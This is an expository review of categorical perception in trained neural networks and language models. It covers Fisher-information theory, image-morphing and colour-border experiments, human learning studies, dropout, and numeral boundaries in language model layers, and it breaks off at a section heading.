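They use the cosine distance, which exaggerates peaks because it grows with the square of the angle when angles are small. For a small angle of θ radians between two representations, the distance is about θ²/2, so an angle of 0.1 gives 0.005 and an angle of 0.2 gives 0.02. If a peak is four times as high as the rest of the curve, the representation turns only twice as far at that step. They chose this distance because it allows comparisons between layers of different sizes and can stand in for Fisher information, a measure of how sharply noisy activity changes with the input. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*,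 computed the Fisher information directly in a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and concluded that the cosine distance had been a sound substitute.

### Making the series

The obvious way to make a series, blending the two images pixel by pixel (90% of the 4 and 10% of the 9, then 80% and 20%, and so on), superimposes them without turning one into the other. For example, if one picture has a white bar in column 1 and another has a white bar in column 5, the halfway blend has two grey bars, whereas a natural intermediate would have one white bar in column 3. A classifier hasn't been trained on such superimposed images, so its response to them reveals little about the boundary between the classes.

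Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made their digit series with an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress an image into a code with its encoder and rebuild the image from that code with its decoder. If the two end images have codes **a** and **b**, the decoder can draw an image for each code (1 − t)**a** + t**b** as t rises from 0 to 1. For example, if the code for each bar picture were the bar's position, the code halfway between 1 and 5 would be 3, and the decoder would draw a single bar in column 3.

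For photographs of dogs and cats, they used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Other researchers had trained it on ImageNet, so the classifier under test was not used to make the images.

### Uneven steps

One advantage of blending is that every step changes the pixels by the same amount. With a decoder, equal steps may barely change the image in one part of the code and change it a lot in another, so a layer can show a peak simply because the images change more there. Cacioli calls such explanations structural, as opposed to the acquired effect of learning a category.

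Three controls help to tell the two apart. Researchers can run the same series through an untrained copy of the network, run a series that stays within one category through the trained network, and measure the distances between neighbouring images in pixels. The invented numbers below illustrate these comparisons when the step across the boundary happens to be twice as large as the others.

| | Step within a category | Step across the boundary | Ratio |
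|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Untrained layer, cosine distance | 0.005 | 0.020 | 4 |
| Trained layer P, cosine distance | 0.010 | 0.040 | 4 |
| Trained layer Q, cosine distance | 0.005 | 0.080 | 16 |

Both trained layers have a peak at the boundary. In layer P, training doubled every distance, so the peak is no more pronounced than in the untrained layer. In layer Q, the peak is four times as pronounced, which means training doubled the angle at the boundary relative to the angles elsewhere. When the series is uneven, a peak alone shows only that the layer separates the two images at the boundary more than it separates neighbouring pairs, so the evidence for learning is the change in the peak's relative height after training.

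Even that doesn't prove the category labels caused the stretch, because a network learns other things about images while it learns to classify them. A better comparison is a network trained on the same images without labels or with different labels.

Uneven spacing can also hide a peak. In *Inducing representational change in the hippocampus through real-time neurofeedback*, a brain-imaging study, people labelled images from a series that turned a bed into a chair. The researchers made the series from three-dimensional models with matching corner points and sampled it every 8 percentage points near the ends and every 4 in the middle, where the labels switch. The finer spacing helps locate the switch, but cosine distances between neighbouring images would make the middle steps look about four times too small.

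### From a 4 to a 9

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first tested a series of 16 images that changed from a 4 to a 9, two digits that classifiers often confuse. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and learned all ten MNIST digits. Before training, the distances between neighbouring images were nearly equal in both layers. After training, they peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9, and the deeper layer was more categorical. Because the distances were nearly equal before training, uneven steps in the series are an unlikely explanation for the peak.

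One series could be a fluke, so they also averaged over many. They paired 100 test images of each digit across classes, which gave 4,500 pairs, and made a series of 50 images for each pair. A series between two digits may pass through something that looks like a third, so they kept a series only if the network gave the two end classes more than 95% of the probability at every image. They also dropped series whose boundary fell too close to one end. This left 1,650 series, which they lined up at the point where the two probabilities crossed.

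In this experiment, the averaged curves peaked in all three hidden layers, and the peak grew with depth. The result applies to the 37% of pairs that the network treats as direct neighbours, which are the pairs for which ambiguity near the boundary matters most. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal plot pixel distances for individual example series but not alongside the average, so the size of the averaged peak in any one layer is hard to interpret. The trend across layers is more convincing because every layer received the same images.

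The last hidden layer need not show a peak just because the output has to switch somewhere. An output layer with large weights can turn small, equal steps in the hidden layer into an abrupt switch, just as people can give sharply divided labels to sounds that they hear as a gradual series.

### From a dog to a cat and back

The photographs are a better test of what the early layers respond to. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a convolutional network on 25,000 pictures of dogs and cats, repeating the training ten times from different random weights. The network classified about 95% of the test images correctly. They then built a circular series of images that went from a dog to a cat, to a different cat, to a different dog and back to the first dog. Each of the four stretches had eight images, including both ends, so the circle had 28. Two stretches cross the category boundary, and the other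 two (cat to cat and dog to dog) are the within-category control. They made one circle of close-ups and one of whole bodies.

In the early convolutional layers, the distances between neighbouring images mostly followed the pixel distances, and both peaked where the animal's tongue appeared. In the last hidden layer, the tongue no longer mattered, and only neighbouring images on opposite sides of the dog–cat boundary were far apart. The last convolutional layer was in between, with a clear peak at the boundary but also noticeable distances within each category.

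This is the most persuasive of their demonstrations because the competing explanation fails on the same images. If the last layer merely passed on the unevenness of the series, its highest peak would also be at the tongue, and it isn't. The demonstration is still small, with only two circles built from the same two kinds of dog and two kinds of cat, although the ten repetitions show that the result doesn't depend on the random starting weights.

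The design of the network may also have helped. Its last hidden layer averages each feature over the whole image, which discards the position of details such as a tongue. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also plot distances for an untrained network with the same averaging, so readers can check the effect of averaging alone. But this comparison cannot show how much of the difference between the last two layers comes from training and how much from averaging features that training had already made more categorical.

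### Borders between hues

In the digit and dog–cat experiments, the researchers trained the network on categories they had chosen. Colour allows a different test, because a network can learn to recognise objects without being given colour names. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such a network still divides hues into categories.

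The researchers froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and replaced its output layer with a new one, which amounts to a linear probe on the last hidden layer. They trained the new layer to classify images of the word "color", printed in various hues at random places on a grey background. Each class used hues from one narrow band of the hue circle. They then tested the network on the word in 100 hues from all around the circle and recorded where its answer switched from one class to the next.

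Moving the bands can show whether the frozen layer represents hue evenly or in categories. Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred at 0° and 60° on the circle. If the layer represents hue evenly, the answer should switch at about 30°, and moving both bands by 10° should move the switch to about 40°. If the layer has a category border at 35°, the switch should stay close to 35° both times. Experimenters had used the same logic with pigeons, which can match colours but can't name them.

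De Vries and colleagues moved the bands in 150 small steps for each number of classes from four to nine, training 900 output layers in total. The switches clustered at certain hues, and a peak-finding algorithm identified seven borders.

These borders were fairly stable but not fixed. To measure how stable they were, the researchers took the patterns of answers for different band positions and slid one along the hue circle until it best matched another, which takes little sliding if the borders are stable. They then compared the amounts of sliding with those from two simulations, one in which the borders moved along with the bands and one in which a network had learned the seven colour categories directly. The real results overlapped 48% with the moving-border simulation and 74% with the categorical one, and differed significantly from both.

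The hue series itself could partly explain the borders. It runs along the edges of the cube of possible red, green and blue values, so only one of the three values changes at a time. The steps are equal in size, but their direction changes abruptly at six hues, and borders might form at these corners. The brightness of the words also changes along the series. De Vries and colleagues therefore tried hues from a circle within a single plane of the cube, and again found borders, though noisier ones. The borders also stayed in similar places when they added distracting differences in brightness.

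### Searching for borders by evolution

Stable borders show where a new classifier switches from one class to another, but not whether the network has categorical perception of colour. De Vries and colleagues reasoned that, if it does, a new output layer should learn to put two hues in the same class faster when they belong to one category than when a border runs between them.

They tested this with an *evolutionary algorithm*, a search procedure that keeps the best of many candidate solutions and recombines them. Each candidate was a set of seven borders, initially placed at random. Each pair of neighbouring borders defined a class, whose training images came from two narrow bands of hue, one just inside each border. The researchers trained the output layer for only three passes through these images, too few to reach its best performance, then used its accuracy as the candidate's score.

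Each generation had 100 candidates. The algorithm kept the best ten unchanged and made the other 90 by combining borders from pairs of parents, favouring high-scoring parents and occasionally shifting a border at random. After 40 generations the leading candidates were nearly identical. The search ran 12 times, and its only input from the earlier experiment was the number of borders.

The search found borders close to the earlier ones, except between green and turquoise, where the earlier peak had also been weak. This supports the claim that the borders mark categories for the network. The borders also affected harder tasks. When the images contained extra words in random colours on a coloured background, errors were lowest for training hues in the middle of a category and rose towards its borders.

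Ten people, including two of the researchers, did a similar matching task on a tablet, and the borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. De Vries and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to recognise objects can contribute to human colour categories without any need for colour words.

Their main control is a second ResNet-18, trained to sort the same ImageNet photographs into natural and man-made scenes. Some of its colour borders were also stable, but they didn't divide the hue circle as humans do. So the training task affects the borders even when the images stay the same. It is less clear that object recognition is crucial, because the scene task also had two classes instead of 1,000 and probably required much less detail. De Vries and colleagues also found that grouping the colours in the ImageNet pictures by similarity, without any recognition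 task, might explain part of the borders.

Later work on colour has paid more attention to what the categories add to plain colour similarity. Akbarinia published an odd-one-out test of vision networks in 2025, using the colour chips of the World Color Survey, a study of colour names across languages. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), that test reduces colour perception to a small set of basic labels, although a colour near a boundary can belong partly to several categories. *Beyond Color Geometry* allows for graded membership and uses a partial correlation, which removes the part of a match that geometric colour distance can explain. If r is the correlation between a network's colour distances and the category distances, and g and h are their respective correlations with geometric distance, the partial correlation is

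(r − gh) / √((1 − g²)(1 − h²)).

For example, if r = 0.5, g = 0.7 and h = 0.6, the partial correlation is only 0.14. Most of the apparent agreement with the categories would then arise because colours in the same category are already similar. This is the same problem as uneven steps, but it is handled here with statistics instead of a better series.

### When do labels change the distances?

A network with random weights is a crude baseline, since a trained network differs from it in everything it has learned about images. Thériault and colleagues used a baseline that isolates the effect of the labels. They trained a network with one hidden layer as an autoencoder and measured the distances between its hidden representations. Then they trained it with category labels until it was right 99% of the time, and measured the distances again. They used the change in average distance between categories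 to measure separation, and the change within categories to measure compression.

Each stimulus was a list of N features with values of 1 or −1. For k of these features, all members of one category had the same value and all members of the other had the opposite value. The remaining features were random.

The categories are hard to tell apart when k is small. Two members of the same category differ in about half of the N − k random features, and each difference adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, so the squared distance averages 2(N − k). For members of different categories it averages 4k + 2(N − k), because they also differ in all k features that mark the category. When 16 of 20 features mark the category, typical distances are about 2.8 within categories and 8.5 between them. When only two of the 20 do, the distances are about 6.0 and 6.6.

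Learning the labels had little effect when k was large. An autoencoder mainly captures the directions in which the stimuli vary most, and with many category features these directions already separate the categories. Thériault and colleagues compare this to learning the words for cats and cars after seeing hundreds of unlabelled pictures of each. As k fell, separation and compression both grew, because the network had to give more weight to the few useful features and less to the rest.

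At the lowest values of k, compression kept growing but separation weakened. The network was suppressing nearly all the features, which shrinks every Euclidean distance, including those between categories. A fall in within-category distances can therefore mean that the whole space has shrunk, so the ratio of between-category to within-category distances is a more reliable measure.

Several members of the same group later tested people and a network on pictures in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues, 2025). The pictures were drawings of fish that differed in the tail, two fins and the mouth. Between one and four of these features indicated the category, depending on the version of the task. The researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder on the easiest version, in which all four did. Separation and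 compression jumped as soon as training with labels began and hardly changed afterwards. The researchers deliberately overfitted the network to a small dataset, which exaggerates the jump, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

Participants trained by trial and error, and about 40% learned the categories. Afterwards, these learners rated fish from different categories as 1.5 points more different on a nine-point scale, and fish from the same category as 1.2 points more alike. Those who failed to learn rated fish from different categories as only slightly more different, and fish from the same category as no more alike. The number of features that marked the category did not detectably affect the size of these changes, although the earlier model suggests that it would. But with only about 35 learners spread over four versions of the task, the researchers could easily have missed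 a moderate effect.

### Is the effect useful or a by-product?

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal regard the stretch as a necessary outcome of efficient learning, because it limits the errors that noise inside a network causes near a boundary. One of their experiments, on a network with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, fits this view. Switching off 70% of the inputs greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off 70% of the units in the deeper hidden layer reduced it only slightly. But a deep layer differs from the input in many ways besides the stretch. For example, its units may duplicate one another, which could also explain the result.

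The simulations of Thériault and colleagues fit better with the effect being a by-product of learning, at least when the categories are distinct to begin with. In that case the network reached 99% accuracy with almost no change in its distances, so good categorisation does not always depend on the effect. On their account, distances change because learning gives weight to useful features and removes it from useless ones. This doesn't contradict Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, because a side effect of reweighting could also protect against noise. To settle the matter, someone would have to remove the stretching of distances in a trained layer while keeping the category readable, then check whether the network makes more errors when noise is added.

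The evidence from people is no more decisive. Pérez-Gay and colleagues suggest that learning installs a filter that makes the relevant features stand out, and they found larger effects in people who learned faster. However, everyone did 200 trials, so fast learners had more practice after working out the categories. Across learners and non-learners, people with a larger effect also showed a larger change in an early brain response, 80 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, which supports a change in perception. A later response, at 400 to 600 milliseconds, predicted the effect better (13% of the variance against 5.5%), so the effect could also come from a change in how people judge what they see.

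Researchers also disagree about whether categories have to influence perception from the top down. Tajima, Tajima and colleagues (2016), in *Population Code Dynamics in Categorical Perception*, modelled colour vision with a network in which units for categories send signals back to units for particular hues. In their model, the advantage at the category boundary is absent when a colour first appears and builds up as the signals circulate, which would explain why it can disappear when people see the colours side by side. By contrast, *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity in the naturalistic domain*, a study of people learning to diagnose skin lesions, attributes the change in perceived similarity to the structure of the categories and the task, not to the learner's labels or beliefs.

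The classifiers of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that a stretch doesn't require feedback. Activity in them flows only from input to output, so the peak between dog and cat must come from weights that training had already set. But categories may not cause the stretch in every case. Tajima and colleagues do not rule out that the sensitivity of the early human visual system might determine which colour categories people form. The cause is also uncertain in the ResNet-18 of de Vries and colleagues, which had no colour labels. Some of its borders may come from the mix of colours in its training photographs.

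## Why learning to classify stretches the space near category boundaries

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal had reason to look for a stretch in trained networks because they had already derived one for populations of neurons. In *Perception of categories* (2011), they start from two sources of error. Categories overlap, so some vowels could belong to either of two categories, and no classifier can remove that ambiguity. Neurons are also noisy, so the same vowel evokes a slightly different pattern each time. Learning can reduce the effect of this noise, but a limited number of neurons can't reduce it equally well for every input. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal therefore work out where reducing it helps most.

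### Two kinds of sensitivity

Suppose the input is a single number x, such as a position on a series of sounds, and a layer responds with noisy activities **r**. The Fisher information F_code(x) measures how sensitive this response is to a small change in x:

F_code(x) = −∫ [∂² ln P(**r**|x)/∂x²] P(**r**|x) d**r**.

Here P(**r**|x) is the probability of the activities **r** when the input is x. If the noise is Gaussian and independent across units, the formula simplifies to a sum over units. A unit with average activity f(x) and a constant noise standard deviation σ contributes (f′(x)/σ)² to the sum. For example, a unit with a slope of 2 and a σ of 0.5 contributes 16.

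Psychologists measure how well people tell two stimuli apart by *d′*, the difference between the average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use a standard result that links the two measures. For inputs a small distance δx apart, and an observer who makes the best possible use of the activity,

d′ = |δx|√F_code(x).

With F_code = 16, two inputs 0.1 apart have a d′ of 0.4, so an observer asked which one lies further along the series would be right 61% of the time. If F_code were four times as large, d′ would double and the observer would be right 71% of the time. A peak in F_code at a category boundary is therefore the peak in discrimination that defines categorical perception.

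The categorical Fisher information, F_cat(x), doesn't depend on the network at all. It measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change along the series:

F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)²/P(y|x),

where P(y|x) is the probability that input x belongs to category y, P′ is the slope of that probability, and the sum runs over the categories.

One of their simulations makes a good worked example. Inputs from category A have a normal distribution around −0.5 and inputs from category B around 0.5. Both distributions have a variance of 0.25, and the categories are equally common. The log odds of B against A are

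[(x + 0.5)² − (x − 0.5)²]/(2 × 0.25) = 4x,

so the probability of B is the logistic function P = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)). Its slope is 4P(1 − P), which gives F_cat = 16P(1 − P). At the boundary, x = 0, P is 0.5 and F_cat is 4. At x = 1, P is 0.98 and F_cat is only about 0.28.

### What noise costs

If F_code is 100 everywhere, no unbiased estimate of x from the activity can have a variance below 1/F_code, so its standard deviation is at least 0.1. At the boundary, the slope of P is 1, so an error of 0.1 in x turns a probability of 0.5 into about 0.4 or 0.6. At x = 1, the slope is only 0.07, and the same error changes P by about 0.007.

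The usual penalty for a wrong probability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a small error Δ is about Δ²/(2P(1 − P)). The average squared error here is P′²/F_code, and putting this in place of Δ² gives F_cat/(2F_code). That is 0.02 at the boundary and 0.0014 at x = 1. The same noise does 14 times more damage at the boundary. Averaging over all inputs, which occur with density p(x), gives the *coding cost*:

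½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx.

An appendix to the 2025 paper by Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal gives a version of this short argument. Their main proof is longer and shows that the coding cost is the information about the category that the noise destroys, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Spending limited sensitivity

The space stretches near the boundary because the code's average sensitivity, F_code, is limited. Without this limit, the best code would have an enormous F_code everywhere and wouldn't need a peak. Suppose only the inputs 0 and 1 occur, equally often, and F_code can't exceed 100 on average. If F_code is 100 at both inputs, the loss is 0.0107 nats. Raising it to 158 at the boundary, x = 0, and lowering it to 42 at x = 1 reduces the loss by a quarter, to 0.0080 nats. Lowering F_code at x = 1 adds little loss because the category there is almost certain.

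How much larger the best F_code is near the boundary than elsewhere depends on which quantity is limited. If the limit applies to the average of F_code, the best F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat. If it applies to the average of ln F_code, which amounts to limiting how much information the layer carries about the input (as in the information bottleneck method), the best F_code is proportional to F_cat. The table gives the best F_code for the two-Gaussian example, scaled to 100 at the boundary.

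| x | Probability of B | F_cat | Best F_code, limit on average F_code | Best F_code, limit on average ln F_code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 65 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 27 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 10 | 1 |

Discrimination, measured by d′, is 1.9 times as good at the boundary as at x = 1 under one limit and 3.8 times as good under the other. Nobody knows which limit describes a real network, where the constraints are on weights and the number of units. So the theory predicts a peak at the boundary, but a measured peak of almost any size would be compatible with it.

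The values also depend on the scale used for x. Relabelling the series with z = 2x reduces both kinds of Fisher information to a quarter and leaves their ratio unchanged. An uneven relabelling that spaces the inputs further apart near the boundary can flatten the peak in F_code. The stretch is therefore relative to the scale the researcher chose for the input, which is why uneven steps caused so much trouble in the image series.

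A layer can have a higher F_code at the boundary if its units' response curves are steepest there. In the 2025 digit experiments, many units' curves were steepest near the point where the network's answer changed, while some units didn't respond to that series at all.

The theory also accounts for the observation, made by Pisoni and Tash in 1974, that listeners take longest to label speech sounds in the region where they are best at telling them apart. The 2011 model accumulates the difference between the outputs for the two categories until the total reaches a threshold, which determines the decision. Near the boundary the two outputs are almost equal, so the total grows slowly, even though the layer encodes the sound more precisely there. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal derived a formula linking labelling time to discrimination and used it to model labelling times that Ylinen and colleagues had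 published in 2005.

### From one layer to a deep network

The early work took the relevant feature x as given. With a photograph, a network has to find the relevant features from thousands of pixel values. The 2025 paper extends the argument to this case, beginning with the *cross-entropy loss*, which most classifiers use in training. For one image, the loss is −ln g, where g is the probability that the output layer gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when g is 0.9 and 0.69 when g is 0.5.

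Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the loss, averaged over all possible inputs, is a sum of three parts:

H(Y|S) + [I(Y;S) − I(Y;R)] + decoding cost.

H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the category Y that remains when the input S is known exactly. In the two-Gaussian example it is about 0.36 nats, and training cannot lower it. The mutual information I(Y;S) is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the category. I(Y;R) is the same quantity for the activity R of the last hidden layer, so the bracket is the coding cost. The decoding cost measures how far the output layer is from turning that activity into the right probabilities. Training can change only I(Y;R) and the decoding cost, so a network that fully minimises the cross-entropy must make I(Y;R) as large as it can.

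Deeper layers can't gain information about the category, because each layer works only from the activity of the one before. So the categoricality index rises with depth because the layers rearrange information that was already in the image.

To see what the rearrangement should look like, they assume that a layer's activity depends on the image through a small number of features, X. For a wide layer,

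I(Y;R) = I(Y;X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx.

The first term is large if the features keep the information that distinguishes the categories. The second term, derived above, is small if F_code is high wherever F_cat is high. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal call this the matching of two metrics. With several features, both kinds of Fisher information become matrices that give the sensitivity in every direction, and the ratio becomes the trace of the product of F_cat and the inverse of F_code. With M categories, F_cat is non-zero in at most M − 1 directions at any point. For two categories, the only such direction is perpendicular to the lines of equal category probability, so sensitivity to changes along the boundary does not reduce the second term.

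They tested this on three overlapping Gaussian categories in a plane, where both matrices can be computed. After training, the layer was most sensitive at the category boundaries, in the direction that crosses them. During training, sensitivity along the boundaries shrank relative to sensitivity across them, except where all three categories overlap and both directions matter.

The two maps agree only qualitatively, and no such comparison exists for photographs because computing F_cat requires the true probability of each category for each image, which nobody knows. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2023), in *Information theoretic study of the neural geometry induced by category learning*, list estimating it as an open problem. For digits, they could show only that F_code peaks where the network's predicted category changes, which is weaker evidence than a match with F_cat.

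### Why the peak can miss the boundary

F_cat can be highest slightly to one side of the boundary, the point where the categories are equally likely. For two categories, it equals P(1 − P)L′(x)², where L is the log odds and L′ its slope. The factor P(1 − P) is always highest at the boundary, but a slope that varies with x can move the peak of F_cat. For two Gaussians, the slope is constant only when they have the same variance, as in the example above, where it is always 4.

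If two categories have means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary between them is at −0.09, but F_cat peaks at about 0.01, where the wide category already has a probability of 0.60. The peak shifts because the narrow category's probability falls off faster and faster as x moves away from it, which makes the log odds steeper on the wide category's side. The shift of 0.10 is a twentieth of the distance between the means. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal find that the shift stays small unless one category is far more variable than the other, in which case the peak can be far from the boundary.

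### Dropout as extra inputs

In 2021 Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used the same geometry to explain why dropout helps networks generalise, building on a 2015 proposal by Bouthillier and colleagues. Suppose an input x evokes a noisy activity **r**. One can search for a *virtual input* that would evoke nearly the same activity without noise. For the next layer, the noise has nearly the same effect as replacing x with this virtual input, so training with dropout resembles training on a larger set of examples.

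If the virtual inputs are treated as unbiased estimates of x, their variance is at least 1/F_code. They should therefore spread widely within a category and narrowly near a boundary. This is useful because each virtual input keeps the label of the original. In the two-Gaussian example, an input at 0.1 is more likely to belong to B. If its virtual inputs have a standard deviation of 0.25, 34% of them land on A's side with the wrong label. With a standard deviation of 0.05, only 2% do. At x = 1 the wider spread is harmless, since only about three virtual inputs in 100,000 cross the boundary.

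Simulations confirmed this pattern. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned the two Gaussian categories while its activities were multiplied by random noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal computed virtual inputs for 10,000 noisy responses to each input, and their variance was smallest at the boundary. In a two-dimensional version, the virtual inputs near the boundary moved closer together during training. They also spread further along the boundary than across it, so the noise varied the examples mostly in the direction that keeps the label correct.

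They speculate that this pattern is why dropout helps. Category learning would let a layer tolerate more noise, and the noise would in turn improve category learning. Dropout should then help most in deep layers, in dense layers and late in training.

Common practice is partly consistent with this. Srivastava and colleagues, who introduced dropout, switched off 10% of the inputs but 50% of the units in the last layers. Morerio and colleagues (2017) got better results by raising the dropout rate during training than by keeping it fixed or lowering it. In Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's CIFAR-10 experiment, the best rate also rose from the input to the second hidden layer. However, they averaged the ten best test scores across training for each rate, which somewhat inflates the results.

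This evidence also fits other explanations. Dense layers have many weights and overfit easily, which is reason enough to give them more dropout. Deeper layers may also tolerate dropout because their units duplicate one another. The practices were known before the explanation was proposed, so they are a weak test of it. A strong test would be to change the stretch in a layer while keeping its depth and width fixed, and check whether the best dropout rate changes too.

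### How far the assumptions hold

The formula for the information lost in coding is an approximation that holds when noise is weak. In the 2011 paper, it requires each pattern of activity to have one most likely input, close to the true one. Many noisy units can meet this condition together because their errors average out. In the two-Gaussian example, setting F_code equal to F_cat everywhere gives a loss of 0.5 nats, which is impossible because the input contains only about 0.34 nats about the category. If F_code is 50 times larger, the formula gives a plausible loss of 0.01 nats. F_code can therefore have the same shape as F_cat, but it must be much larger everywhere for the approximation to hold.

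Whether the noise is independent across units matters more than its exact distribution. Suppose two units have slopes of 1 and −1, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. Independent noise gives an F_code of 2. If the noise has a correlation of 0.8 between the units, F_code is 10, because subtracting one activity from the other cancels most of the noise. If both slopes are 1, the same correlation gives an F_code of only 1.1. The distance between the average activities is the same in all three cases, so with correlated noise a layer could become more sensitive at a boundary without any visible stretch.

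The assumption of a few underlying features is plausible for a series of morphed digits, which varies along one dimension by construction, but it is harder to check for ImageNet. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal cite a test on artificial data that had many dimensions but was generated from two. A network that learned ten categories from this data also arranged its hidden activity along two dimensions, which shows that a network can find a low-dimensional space when the data has one.

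Real categories may also overlap too little for the argument to matter much. The coding cost weights each input by how often it occurs, and almost no photographs show an animal halfway between a dog and a cat. In the two-Gaussian example, reducing the standard deviations from 0.5 to 0.1 raises F_cat at the boundary from 4 to 2,500. But the density of inputs there falls from 0.48 to 0.000015, so their product drops from 1.9 to 0.04. The ideal peak is still at the boundary in theory, but a network would lose very little without it. The theory also assumes that the network has adapted to the full distribution of inputs, whereas training on a finite set of examples puts even less pressure on it to represent that region accurately.

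Networks without noise are the hardest case for this argument, because it doesn't explain why they would stretch the space near category boundaries. If a layer is noiseless, any two inputs with different activities are perfectly distinguishable, so F_code is infinite and the formula gives a coding cost of zero however the layer spaces its inputs. Yet many classifiers train without dropout or other noise in their units. The categoricality index rose with depth even in digit networks trained without dropout, so noise can't be the whole explanation for categorical representations.

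Using the cosine distance in noiseless networks also requires assuming that any added noise would be equal and independent across units. Under that assumption, F_code is proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the average activities of neighbouring inputs. The cosine distance behaves similarly but does not reflect changes in the overall strength of the activity. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal compared it with F_code on a series of 31 images from 4 to 9, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and independent noise in the last one. After they rescaled one curve to fit the other, the two nearly coincided. They repeated the comparison on a series from 1 to 7 and in a network with four hidden layers. The results support using the cosine distance to locate a peak in networks of that kind. They do not show how well it works with correlated noise, where F_code is hard to compute.

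The derivation and these simulations both come from Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal. They cite recordings in animals by Xin and colleagues (2019) and Okazawa and colleagues (2021) as showing the predicted expansion near a learned boundary, and these recordings provide some outside support.

### Other categories

A code that is ideal for one set of categories is not necessarily ideal for another, because F_cat depends on the labels. Suppose a layer has learned the two Gaussian categories with F_code at 50 times F_cat, so that F_code is 200 at x = 0 and 14 at x = 1. If we then use the layer for two new categories with an equally steep boundary at x = 1, the new F_cat is 4 there, and the information lost locally is 4/(2 × 14), or 0.14 nats, compared with 0.01 at the old boundary. If the new boundary were at x = 0, the same layer would work well for the new categories.

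The loss can be worse when the new categories differ in a feature that the old ones don't depend on, such as shape in a layer that has learned to sort by colour. F_cat for the old categories is zero along that feature, so the coding cost is the same whether the layer keeps or discards it.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest using the categoricality index to decide which layers to retrain when adapting a network to a new task. They would keep the less categorical early layers and retrain the more categorical later ones, while considering how much the two tasks overlap. They expect this to work but did not test it.

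## Testing language and speech networks for categorical perception

The theory of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explains why a network that learns category labels should stretch its space at the boundaries between categories. Language models and many speech networks learn without such labels. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and a speech network such as wav2vec 2.0 learns to identify hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding sound. If their layers also stretch at category boundaries, something other than training on labels can cause the stretching.

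### Numerals around 10 and 100

The most detailed test of language models is in Cacioli's 2026 preprint. He used six open models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Five were chat models, and the sixth was the base version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions. He publicly registered his hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

The category boundary lies between 9 and 10, where numerals go from one digit to two. Each model processed the numbers from 4 to 20 in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed". Cacioli averaged each number's representations over four sentences, computed the RDM for each layer and used RSA to compare it with several model matrices.

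The main comparison was between two of these matrices. The *continuous* matrix contains only the log distance, |ln x − ln y|, which makes 5 and 10 as far apart as 10 and 20. A companion study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), had found that log distance describes number representations in language models better than the plain difference does. The *boundary* matrix adds 1 to the log distance whenever one number is below 10 and the other is not.

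| Pair | Continuous matrix | Boundary matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8 and 11 | 0.32 | 1.32 |

The added constant is so large that every pair that crosses the boundary is further apart than any pair that doesn't. For example, 9 is further from 10 than from 4. A layer that spaced the numbers smoothly would match the continuous matrix better, so the boundary matrix isn't guaranteed to fit better.

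It performed best in every layer of the main analysis, which covered a middle band of 15 to 23 layers in each model. The same was true in a second series, from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. To estimate how much the boundary contributes, Cacioli first predicted a layer's distances from log distance alone, then added an indicator for crossing the boundary. For the boundary at 10, the indicator explained a further 5 to 27% of the variance, depending on the model.

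| Model | Tokens in 9 and in 10 | Gain in correlation at 10 | Extra variance explained at 10 | Gain in correlation at 100 | Named the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1, 1 | 0.023 | 5% | 0.319 | no |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1, 1 | 0.032 | 7% | 0.305 | not testable |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1, 2 | 0.035 | 8% | 0.162 | yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2, 3 | 0.060 | 15% | 0.268 | no |
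| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 1, 2 | 0.063 | 17% | 0.279 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2, 3 | 0.087 | 27% | 0.476 | no |

The gains at 100 are 4 to 14 times as large as those at 10, partly because log distance alone described the second series badly, which left more room for improvement. Its best correlation in that series was only 0.14 in Mistral and 0.44 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even the boundary matrix never correlated above 0.32 with Mistral's distances there.

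The step from each number to the next is closer to what a discrimination experiment measures. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average of the other steps, whereas log spacing alone would make it about 1.05 times. So there is a stretch at 10, but it is much smaller than the roughly tenfold step in the boundary matrix.

### Is it the boundary or the method?

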